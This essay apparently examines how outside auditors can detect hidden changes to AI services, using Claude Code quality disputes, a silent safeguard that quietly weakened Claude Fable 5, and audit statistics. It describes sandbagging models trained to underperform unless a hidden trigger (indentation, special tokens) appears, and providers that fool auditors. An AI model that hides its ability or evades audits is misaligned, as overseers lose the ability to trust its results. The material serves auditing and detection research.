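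*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that requests a single output token, averages the log-probabilities over repeated requests and tests whether they have changed. It detected changes as small as one additional training step and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It works only where the provider returns log-probabilities, which chat apps generally don't.

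Such sensitivity makes the result harder to interpret, because a new type of chip or a software update could shift the numbers without any noticeable effect on users. An auditor who cares only about larger changes can use an equivalence test, as in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026). The auditor chooses the largest acceptable difference, and the test assumes that the real difference is larger until the evidence shows otherwise. A pass then supports the claim that the versions are close, whereas two versions may pass an ordinary test simply because the sample was too small.

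### From a difference to its cause

Like the test for a hidden system prompt, these tests can't show whether the change was in the weights, their compression, the prompt or the sampling settings. For example, Gao and colleagues noticed that Perplexity's replies were less varied than those from Meta's weights. A lower temperature would have that effect, but so could other changes.

If a model's weights are open, an auditor can build a copy for each suspected cause and repeat the test. One copy might use compressed weights, another a lower temperature and a third an extra system prompt. If the endpoint's replies clearly differ from a copy's, the auditor can rule out that cause, at least in the form tested. The 11 flagged Llama endpoints had already failed to match the half-precision weights, so half precision, a common setting, couldn't alone explain their replies.

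If a modified copy behaves like the system being studied, the modifications are only a possible explanation, because a different combination of changes might match equally well. An auditor can't build such copies of a closed model. An API customer can vary the prompt and some settings, but only the provider can swap the weights or turn off the filter while keeping everything else the same.

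## How well have outside diagnoses matched companies' later findings?

Outsiders have been good at noticing that a product got worse but poor at working out why. In the cases below, the company eventually confirmed a problem but often gave a cause that its critics hadn't named. The company's own staff sometimes struggled to find the cause too, even with full access to the system.

The most detailed case concerns Claude Code in early 2026. An outsider's measurements became public on 2 April and Anthropic published its findings on 23 April, so readers can compare the two claim by claim.

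### One engineer's logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*. Her complaint drew on 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of the model's written reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads or edits a file or runs a command.

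The logs seem to belong to another engineer, Ben Vanik, although news reports generally treated them as Laurenzo's. An analysis with the same totals appears under Vanik's account, and benvanik (2026) explains in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that Claude produced it from "my extensive data". The logs cover one person's work on four projects.

The model read 6.6 files for every edit it made between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

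The analysis also estimated how much the model was reasoning. By 12 March, Claude Code had stopped storing readable reasoning in these logs, but each reasoning block still carried a signature, a string of characters that grows with the length of the reasoning. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.971. Judging by the signatures, the median length of a reasoning block fell 67%, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February.

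The analysis linked the decline in quality to the hiding of the reasoning, saying that the two coincided "precisely". The hiding affected 1.5% of blocks on 5 March and all of them a week later. The analysis also inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to how busy its servers were.

These figures are much better evidence of a change than of its cause, partly because Vanik's work changed at the same time. He went from running one to three sessions at once in February to running ten or more across ten projects, and his API requests rose about 80-fold from February to March. The published percentages imply roughly 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the second. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Issue* suspected that so many agents had left the code too tangled for any model to maintain. That could explain more mistakes, but it's less clear why it would make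 the model read less before editing.

Vanik's script for catching the model making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but that difference probably means little. He wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script didn't exist yet. Running its list of phrases over the February logs would have been a fairer comparison.

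### Anthropic's first reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He said it saved the time needed to produce summaries for users and did not affect how much the model reasoned. He added that Claude's analysis of logs with no reasoning in them might not have accounted for the reasoning that still took place.

That objection doesn't refute the 67% figure, which came from the signatures and from a period when the reasoning was still visible. Cherny responded to that figure separately by naming two changed defaults. On 9 February, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. On 3 March, the default effort dropped to medium. Only the first change came early enough to explain a fall in late February.

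A few hours later, bcherny reported on five transcripts from another user. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't responsible. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allowing too little reasoning, and suggested disabling it. One user reported a huge improvement after turning it off, but the person whose transcripts he had read still got poor results.

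### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them in the model's weights:

| Change | In force | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Serving-level |
| Earlier reasoning deleted again and again | 26 March to 10 April | Serving-level |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Prompt-level |

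Anthropic lowered the default effort because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay at medium effort. The company later called its decision the wrong tradeoff.

The second change, a feature meant to save time and tokens, had a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. The feature was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working, but with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Each deletion also invalidated the prompt cache, which Anthropic believes used up people's allowances faster.

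The third change added a prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

An outsider could in principle have run the same comparison, since Claude Code lets users supply their own system prompt. But the line was in place for only four days, and if it lowered the share of tasks the model completed from 70% to 67%, a tester would have needed about 3,750 tasks with the line and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

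Anthropic's staff began to investigate in early March, but at first they couldn't reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in their evaluations. Many of them weren't using the same build as the public. Two unrelated experiments also masked the caching fault, which took more than a week to find and confirm. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 sessions open that had been idle for an hour or more, and estimates that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. An evaluation that starts every task in a new session would never trigger the fault. An independent tracker that one sceptic on Hacker News cited as showing no decline may have missed it for the same reason.

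### Scoring the outside claims

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's complaint "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. They do, but the timing doesn't match. The logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the brevity instruction, and the caching fault overlaps with only their last week. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. That was about 83% of its eventual fall to 2.0.

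| Outside claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March | Right | Anthropic confirmed two harmful changes that month |
| The decline began in February | Unresolved | Adaptive thinking arrived then, but Anthropic's findings start on 4 March |
| Reasoning fell by 67% | Unresolved | Cherny named a change that would have affected it but gave no figure |
| The decline coincided with the hiding of reasoning | Wrong | Most of the measured decline came earlier |
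| Reasoning depended on server load | Unresolved | The logs give little support, and Anthropic denies it |
| Anthropic lowered the effort secretly | Wrong | It listed the change publicly and showed users a message |

The release of Opus 4.6 also makes the February decline harder to explain. The logs begin on 30 January, before the release, so the good period includes work by two models unless Vanik used some other model throughout. Opus 4.6 introduced both new weights and a new way of allotting reasoning, and either could have changed how many files the model read.

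The claim about load looks weak even on the analysis's own numbers. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was longer during working hours (589 characters) than in the evening and at night (485), the reverse of what many users expected. The analysis instead cited larger swings from hour to hour. The highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest before that date and 8.8 times the lowest afterwards. But the new peak, at 1 a.m., came from only 13 of nearly 11,000 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again.

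A Hacker News user who claimed to have written the analysis went further in the same discussion, accusing Anthropic of varying reasoning by load and hiding it "so no one could notice". The user put the remaining depth at about a tenth of normal, whereas the analysis had put it at about a quarter. The user also reported working at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings had been in place all along, neither of the defaults Cherny named could explain the decline, but the user didn't say when they chose them. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a Microsoft research manager also complained of sloppy work at maximum effort. So the lower default can't explain all the complaints, though the caching fault might account for some of these cases.

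Anthropic's intentions are harder to judge. The company wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models", which may be true of the weights, but it deliberately chose a lower effort setting that its own tests had linked to slightly worse work. It said it did this because of delay and users' token allowances. Lower effort also saves Anthropic computing power, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

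### Other evidence from users

The most widely shared benchmark result was among the weakest evidence. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and concluded that the model had been "nerfed". The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the tasks the two runs shared, he found a fall of only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

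Another complaint was much more accurate. After examining nearly 120,000 API calls from two machines, a user concluded that Claude Code had started storing prompts for five minutes instead of an hour. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company had deliberately made such a change on 6 March, but disputed that it generally made Claude Code more expensive. As with the rerouted Codex user, a record of what the software had done was better evidence than an impression of its quality. But Cherny added that turning off data collection could also produce the five-minute setting, so the same log entry might have had a different cause on another machine.

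When a subscriber's allowance ran out early in late March, there were several possible causes. On 26 March, the day the caching fault appeared, Anthropic also announced that subscribers would use up their allowances faster during peak hours. It expected about 7% of users to reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. Anthropic openly made this change because of demand, and VentureBeat suggests that this made people more willing to believe the company had reduced quality for the same reason.

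Some of the complaints may have had no technical cause. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, in which people get used to a tool that once impressed them and begin to notice its flaws. Habituation can't explain everything, since some faults were confirmed, but not every disappointed user had necessarily encountered one of them.

### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

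Anthropic had faced a similar dispute the year before. Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, and some users suspected the company of weakening its models to save computing power. In its first notice, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of lower quality in Claude Opus 4.1 to a software rollout. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described two bugs in other models, and three days later the company added Opus 3 to the affected models. Its postmortem of 17 September described three bugs in all.

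The first was the routing fault that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted while it lasted. Even at a constant 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a developer who used Claude through Google could honestly report that nothing was wrong.

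The second bug gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely belonged in the reply. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer. This symptom was unusually informative because a company that quietly switched to a cheaper model would have no reason to produce it.

The third bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes left out the most probable one. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Since batch sizes depend on how busy the servers are, users who felt that Claude got worse at certain hours could have been right. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that could also be true, because a bug can make quality depend on load without the company choosing to reduce it.

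The suspicious users were right that quality had fallen, and their reports helped find the cause, but they were wrong about intent if Anthropic's account is accurate. The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also inferred part of its diagnosis from symptoms. For Opus 3, it acted on user reports that were compatible with the third bug. It never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4, but removed the new code there as a precaution.

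### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, the model began to praise almost anything users wrote, and the company later withdrew the update. People who had extracted ChatGPT's system prompt compared copies from before and after OpenAI's first attempt at a fix. The older copy told the model to match the user's tone, and the newer one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Even with the prompt text to examine, outsiders could easily be misled into concluding that the old instruction had caused the excessive praise.

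In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI mainly blamed training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It had edited the prompt as a quick fix while it prepared to restore the earlier model.

The outside comparison correctly identified a change in the prompt, but that change was part of the repair. A prompt can reduce a fault in the weights, so an improvement after an edit doesn't show that the old wording caused the fault. Comparing the prompts from just before and just after 25 April would have been more useful. If they were the same, the prompt alone couldn't explain why the model's behaviour changed that day, though it might have worsened the flattery produced by the new weights.

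### A postmortem as evidence

All these verdicts rely on what the companies chose to publish, and the companies had a stake in the answer. When Anthropic issued its findings on Claude Code, it was reportedly preparing to go public, and some customers were leaving. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over the previous weeks the company had first implied that nothing was wrong, then described the changes as improvements users had asked for, and only later as mistakes. On 11 April, a member of the Claude Code team said Anthropic had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. The company had fixed the caching fault the day before, but didn't explain it publicly for another 12 days.

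Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a bug that made its product forgetful, so its admission deserves more trust than its statements that the API was unaffected and that it never degrades models on purpose. Those statements protect the company and need more support from other sources. Nolan also quotes the company as saying that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. This gives it a possible motive for rationing, but isn't evidence that it did so.

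A postmortem that doesn't mention a cause hasn't ruled it out. Cherny had suspected adaptive thinking after reading real transcripts, but the findings of 23 April don't mention it. They also don't discuss Claude Code's practice of sending some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. InfoQ reports that Reddit users had complained about this practice, which was visible only in detailed logs.

InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who found brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The wording the user quoted, "short and concise", differs from the 25- and 100-word limits, so it may have been a separate instruction. The user's workaround improved the results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five bad habits at once, so the improvement can't show that brevity was to blame.

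The 2025 postmortem describes the wrong servers as configured for very long conversations, but does not state whether they ran the same weights as the intended servers. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that they ran a differently trained model, and argued that users were owed more openness than the postmortem offered. If that guess is right, the routing fault sent users to a model with different weights.

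The cases that can be scored are also a biased sample. A company that investigates complaints and finds nothing rarely publishes a long report, so false alarms seldom enter the record, which makes users look more reliable than they are. Any faults that companies find but don't disclose have the opposite effect.

Outsiders can check some parts of Anthropic's 2026 account. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, and the requests it sends include both the effort setting and the command to delete old reasoning. Someone with a copy of the program from late March could leave a session idle for an hour, intercept the next few requests and see whether the command appeared in each one. Vanik had already used a similar method to confirm that replies no longer contained readable reasoning. But interception can't show how much computing power Anthropic allotted to a request after it reached the company's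 servers, which is what the people who suspected rationing wanted to know.

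## Could outsiders detect a hidden change that affects few users?

Outsiders who test at random would almost certainly miss a hidden change that affects few users. Even if one of their requests triggered it, they would probably mistake the result for an ordinary weak answer. They are much more likely to detect the change if they know which requests trigger it and can send the same requests to a version without it. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard of this kind, and the public learned of it because the company had described it in a document.

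### Fable 5's silent safeguard

In its launch post on 9 June, Anthropic listed three areas covered by classifiers and promised to tell users about every fallback. It disclosed a fourth area only in the system card, a 319-page report on the model's safety. It wrote there that it would limit Fable's effectiveness, without telling users, when they asked for help with frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models.

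*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, in which Anthropic said it would use methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, rather than fall back to another model. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of weights, which a company can apply to some requests and not others. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

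Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage and believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced an intervention of this kind. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a backlash built up within hours of the release and traced it to the paragraph in the card. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reported that researchers found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, but the safeguard didn't reroute anything. Given that error and Goldman's account, the Engadget article is poor evidence that anyone detected the safeguard from Fable's behaviour.

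Within about two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did (statements collected in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). On 11 June it rewrote the passage in the system card, which now mentions the silent version only in the list of changes and in a short section on the model's welfare.

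### A cause in several layers at once

This safeguard can involve the model, the prompt and the classifier, so an answer it affects may have more than one of these causes. When the classifier detects the topic, it triggers a change in the model's input or in how the model computes. The classifier does not block the request or pass it to another model, and the original model generates the whole reply.

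If Anthropic edits the prompt, the immediate cause of a weak answer is prompt-level, but a classifier-level cause led to the edit. If Anthropic loads fine-tuned weights, the immediate cause is model-level, even though Fable's usual weights are unchanged. Steering changes neither the text nor the weights, so it is closest to a serving-level cause. Anthropic listed these three methods only as examples, and even a reader of the card couldn't have traced a particular weak answer to one of them.

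Most of the usual clues would also be missing. The reply would contain no stock sentence, the stream wouldn't break off, the developer would get no error code, and the model name on the reply would be correct. The answer would only be somewhat worse than it could have been, and capable models make mistakes even without a hidden change.

Outsiders might still notice a clumsy intervention. Anthropic reports in the revised card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which an attentive user might have found strange. The company says that these failures led to apparent distress in the model, and that with the launched version the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard. It doesn't say whether any unusual reasoning remained.

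### How many requests an auditor would need

If a hidden change affects a share r of requests, the chance that n random requests include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a hidden change affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor needs to send about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one affected reply. The auditor would expect about three affected replies in total, but would have no way to pick them out.

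Now suppose that the safeguard lowers the share of tasks Fable completes from 80% to 70%. This figure is invented, since Anthropic didn't publish the real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks in each group. Here that comes to 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 affected tasks and 290 unaffected ones. At 0.03%, collecting 290 affected tasks takes nearly a million random requests. An auditor who used every unaffected request for comparison could manage with about 550,000.

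Both of those totals assume that somebody has marked the affected requests. Without marks, the auditor can compare only overall success rates, and the safeguard lowers the overall rate from 80% to 79.997%. The same formula gives these sample sizes:

| What the auditor compares | Share affected | Tasks needed with the safeguard, and again without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 0.03% | About 2.8 billion |
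| All requests from one heavily affected organisation | 30% | About 2,900 |
| Test tasks on the topic, if the classifier catches half | 50% | About 1,090 |
| Test tasks on the topic, if the classifier catches all | 100% | About 290 |

The 30% figure is based on Anthropic's own estimate. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of all traffic, and that traffic comes from 0.1% of organisations that send an average amount, it affects 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if these organisations are unusually heavy users. A change that affects very little of the overall traffic could still spoil much of one laboratory's work.

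*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when the expected number of requests that trigger a hidden behaviour is small, no black-box tester can reliably estimate the risk from every system with such a behaviour. This holds even if the tester chooses each request based on earlier replies. For example, if each request has a 0.03% chance of triggering the behaviour, a thousand requests would trigger it only 0.3 times on average. But this is a worst-case result, and the proof for testers who adapt their requests uses a trigger designed to be hard to find, whereas a trigger based on topic would be much easier to guess.

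Anthropic's description suggests that the topic triggered the safeguard, and that the effect was concentrated in a few organisations because few do this work. An auditor could therefore have written a few hundred tasks about training pipelines. Finding a version of Fable without the safeguard for comparison would have been harder. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same weights, so it would have been the natural choice if Anthropic had left the safeguard off that model. Comparing Fable's results on those tasks with its results on ordinary programming tasks would have been much less convincing, because a model may be worse at building training pipelines than websites even without a safeguard.

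Since the reversal, outsiders can see a notice when the classifier fires, which makes it easier to study what triggers it. But the answer now comes from an Opus model in those cases, so they can no longer measure how much the silent version weakened Fable.

Targeted tasks wouldn't help if the customer's identity triggered the change. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could apply hidden changes to a demographic group, a political party or a single person. An auditor's account would almost always be unaffected, and even a million requests from it would not reveal what other users received. If the change affected one organisation in a thousand, the auditor would need to recruit about 3,000 organisations at random for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Recruiting people who had reason to think they were targets would take far less effort.

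Even a switch to a different model can be hard to detect from test scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, the system fell back to Opus 4.8. If each score came from 445 independent trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. The fallback made little difference partly because Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own. From the scores alone, a tester couldn't have confidently said that another model had taken over about a fifth of the trials.

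A reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was using Fable to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when it fell back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard, and what critics feared

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable protections. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also be effective against those most willing to break them.

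Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden because users can probe a visible one. An attacker learns from each notice whether the classifier fired, and can find its limits over many attempts. Anthropic said visible safeguards must therefore be robust, which takes time, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The trade-off seems to have been real, because Anthropic warned after the reversal that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

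Secrecy also has limits as a defence. Another commenter on the same post argued that a well-funded competitor would study the pattern of weak answers and learn to recognise it, while ordinary users without those resources would remain unaware. Someone replied that this might be difficult for a competitor who had never seen Fable's full ability in this area. The reply is persuasive if the competitor has nothing to compare Fable with, but the competitor's engineers could judge many of the answers themselves and would know better than most auditors which tasks to try.

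*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also discusses why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards if hiding works better against attackers. Speed may be part of the explanation, since Anthropic had run misuse classifiers before, whereas the restriction on model development was new and the company wanted to release Fable quickly.

The same post makes two objections that bear on detection. First, people who don't know that a safeguard has affected them can't report a false positive, so the company loses both a source of corrections and a reason to make them. Second, the safeguard could grow in scope without outsiders noticing, because users would see only a general decline and couldn't tell whether the model or the safeguard caused it. The first objection also weakens Anthropic's case that the safeguard was narrow. "Very few false positives" was the company's own estimate,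 and the users best placed to dispute it had no way of knowing that they were affected.

The biology classifier is a partial comparison because its fallbacks were visible. People complained about them publicly, and Anthropic retrained the classifier in August to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The complaints may not have caused the improvement, since Anthropic had promised from the start to make its classifiers more precise. But outsiders could see the problem and later check whether their own questions got through.

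Researchers also worried that they could no longer trust results obtained with Fable. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". He wrote that he couldn't trust Fable in his own field. Some safety researchers also held back from using it because they couldn't tell whether their work was close enough to frontier development to trigger the safeguard.

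How reasonable that suspicion was depends on who had it. In the invented figures, Fable fails 30% of affected tasks and 20% of the rest, so a failure is 1.5 times as probable under the safeguard. For a random request, one failure raises the probability that the safeguard was active from 0.03% to only about 0.045%. For someone in an organisation with 30% of its requests affected, it raises the probability from 30% to 39%. Only the second person has a good reason to blame the safeguard, but neither knows which group they are in.

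Visible fallback removes much of this doubt, and outside evaluators have already used it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and a separate log recorded the switches to Opus 4.8. The evaluators could therefore score the tasks that only Fable worked on separately from those that Opus partly or wholly answered. With a silent safeguard, they would have had one mixed score that they couldn't split by model.

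The restriction also conflicted with what Anthropic had said about the model. Forethought points out that Anthropic wrote in Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, that Claude should make clear where it is failing to help and should not underperform deceptively. Even if training had fully instilled this behavior, the software around the model would still have produced the opposite result. Forethought therefore wants such commitments to cover the whole system. Other critics objected to the restriction itself, which remained after the reversal. Willison welcomed the new notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

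### Services that treat auditors differently

Anthropic published its policy, and nothing suggests that it treated auditors differently from other customers. A less open company could exempt anyone who appeared to be testing it.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from advertising. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. The regulators found fewer scam ads, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

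A provider may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people, and an auditor who allows a limited gap between the groups' approval rates. If the true gap exceeds the limit by g, and the smaller group has n₁ people in the test, the provider must change at least g × n₁ answers. With 400 test cases split equally and an excess of one percentage point, the minimum is 0.01 × 200, or two answers.

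The auditor can include some cases whose true answers they already know, for instance from querying the public service as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k known cases exposes it is

1 − (1 − q × m / n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a known case. Even with 100 known cases and a provider that recognises none of them, two changed answers out of 400 would escape detection about 61% of the time.

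Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test questions in a much larger set, all of which the provider must answer first. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries without revealing which ones, to collect only the answers that count. A provider that wants to be sure of passing has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. The method requires a regulator who can compel the provider to take part. Godinot and colleagues developed it for yes-or-no decisions, which are much easier to compare than a chatbot's varying replies.

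*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies a platform that shows one model to its users and another to the auditor. The auditor can detect this only if it already knows something about which answers are likely. For a hidden limit on programming help, it could know how well ordinary customers had recently done on a set of tasks with the same model. If the auditor's official account did much better on those tasks, the provider would need to explain the difference.

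### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A silently weakened model resembles one that hides its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The reasons differ, but in both cases testers see a poor result and must decide whether the system could have done better.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a tester can't distinguish a weaker system from a perfect imitation of it by their behaviour. Harder questions don't help, but a tester can catch an imperfect imitation by asking a question on which its reply differs from the weaker system's in a way the tester can recognise.

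*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) showed that an imitation doesn't have to be perfect to work. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those two. Both were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.3, trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unless a hidden signal was present.

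The signal for one of the models, Oak, was the indentation in the description of its tools. Oak did badly at hacking exercises with the usual four spaces and well with two. The other model, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task until it received a string of special tokens. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar found all 11 with the signal. Without it, Cedar found only eight, an error that did not look deliberate, and the small model it was imitating found six.

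The detectives had 160 hours for the first phase, the models' full weights and an honest small model for comparison. They relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and classified one of the five models correctly. They were at least 90% confident that each of the three innocent models was sandbagging, partly because the first team had given two of them odd behaviors such as switching languages. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

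In the second phase they could train the models, and got two out of five right. They identified Cedar this time, but changed their minds about Oak, which they had correctly suspected before. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Later analysis found that training on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that test. It sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The main game had only one team trying to detect sandbagging and two sandbagging models, too few to estimate a general detection rate. The first team also trained its models specifically to deceive, so accidental underperformance might be easier to find.

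Fable's silent safeguard would have been easier to investigate in one respect, because the system card named the topic to test. But outside investigators would have had only the model's replies, without its weights or any way to retrain it.

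## What do auditors, courts and regulators need beyond black-box access?

To tell whether the model, the prompt or a safety classifier caused an answer, auditors, courts and regulators need records from inside the product or the power to run it with one of those parts changed. But someone who only wants to show that a product harmed a user can often rely on what the product did as a whole, without identifying which part was responsible.

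### When the layer matters

Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot tells a parent to give a child too much of a medicine. One company made the model, a second built the chatbot around it, and a third supplied a filter that edits the replies. The parent can use a saved copy of the conversation to prove what the chatbot wrote, and a doctor can testify about the harm. Neither kind of evidence depends on whether the dose came from the model's weights or from an outdated table in the chatbot's instructions, or on whether the filter deleted a warning to check the label.

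Whoever has to repair the chatbot needs to know which layer caused the mistake, because correcting the table takes minutes but won't help if the weights are at fault. The layer also affects where the mistake is likely to recur, since an outdated table affects one pharmacy, while a fault in the weights could affect every product built on the same model. The three companies will also want to know which of them has to pay.

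An auditor usually asks how often a product goes wrong, while a court may have to decide what caused one reply. Suppose tests show that the chatbot gives an excessive dose in 12% of attempts with the table in its instructions and in 1% without it. If the table never prevents a mistake, 11 of every 12 excessive doses would not have occurred without it, so it probably caused the one this parent received. But if the rate without the table is 7%, the table was necessary for only 5 in 12, or 42%. A court that decides on what is more likely than not couldn't conclude from that figure alone that the table caused the error, even though the table raised the error rate by about 70%. It would need evidence about this reply, for example that the dose exactly matched the outdated figure in the table.

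### How much access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two further kinds of access. White-box access lets them examine a model's weights and activations and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives them the source code, documentation, deployment details and results of the company's own tests. They also argue that an auditor with only black-box access can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system.

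In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call black-box access the minimum an auditor needs. It lets an auditor test a product without seeing trade secrets, try situations that haven't yet arisen, and reuse the same test after the company changes its design. It also makes large tests easier, because a hiring program will answer thousands of test applications, which a firm's human recruiters would not. Their main reason is that the results describe the finished system, which training data alone can't do because the same data can produce many different models.

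The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal whether a developer followed good practice or what it intended, and may not show whether the system went wrong in a particular case. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a system is useful.

Cen and Alur's own notation shows why their minimum isn't enough to identify a layer. They treat an AI system as a function f that assigns probabilities to outputs for each input, and a legal requirement as a function g. The system complies if

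g(f) ≤ 0

If a rule allowed excessive doses in at most 1% of answers, g(f) would be the true rate of such answers minus 1 percentage point. Two observationally equivalent products have the same f, and therefore the same g(f), whatever parts they contain. A regulator can enforce a rule of this form without knowing whether the model, the prompt or a safety classifier caused the answers, but no test of f will reveal which one did.

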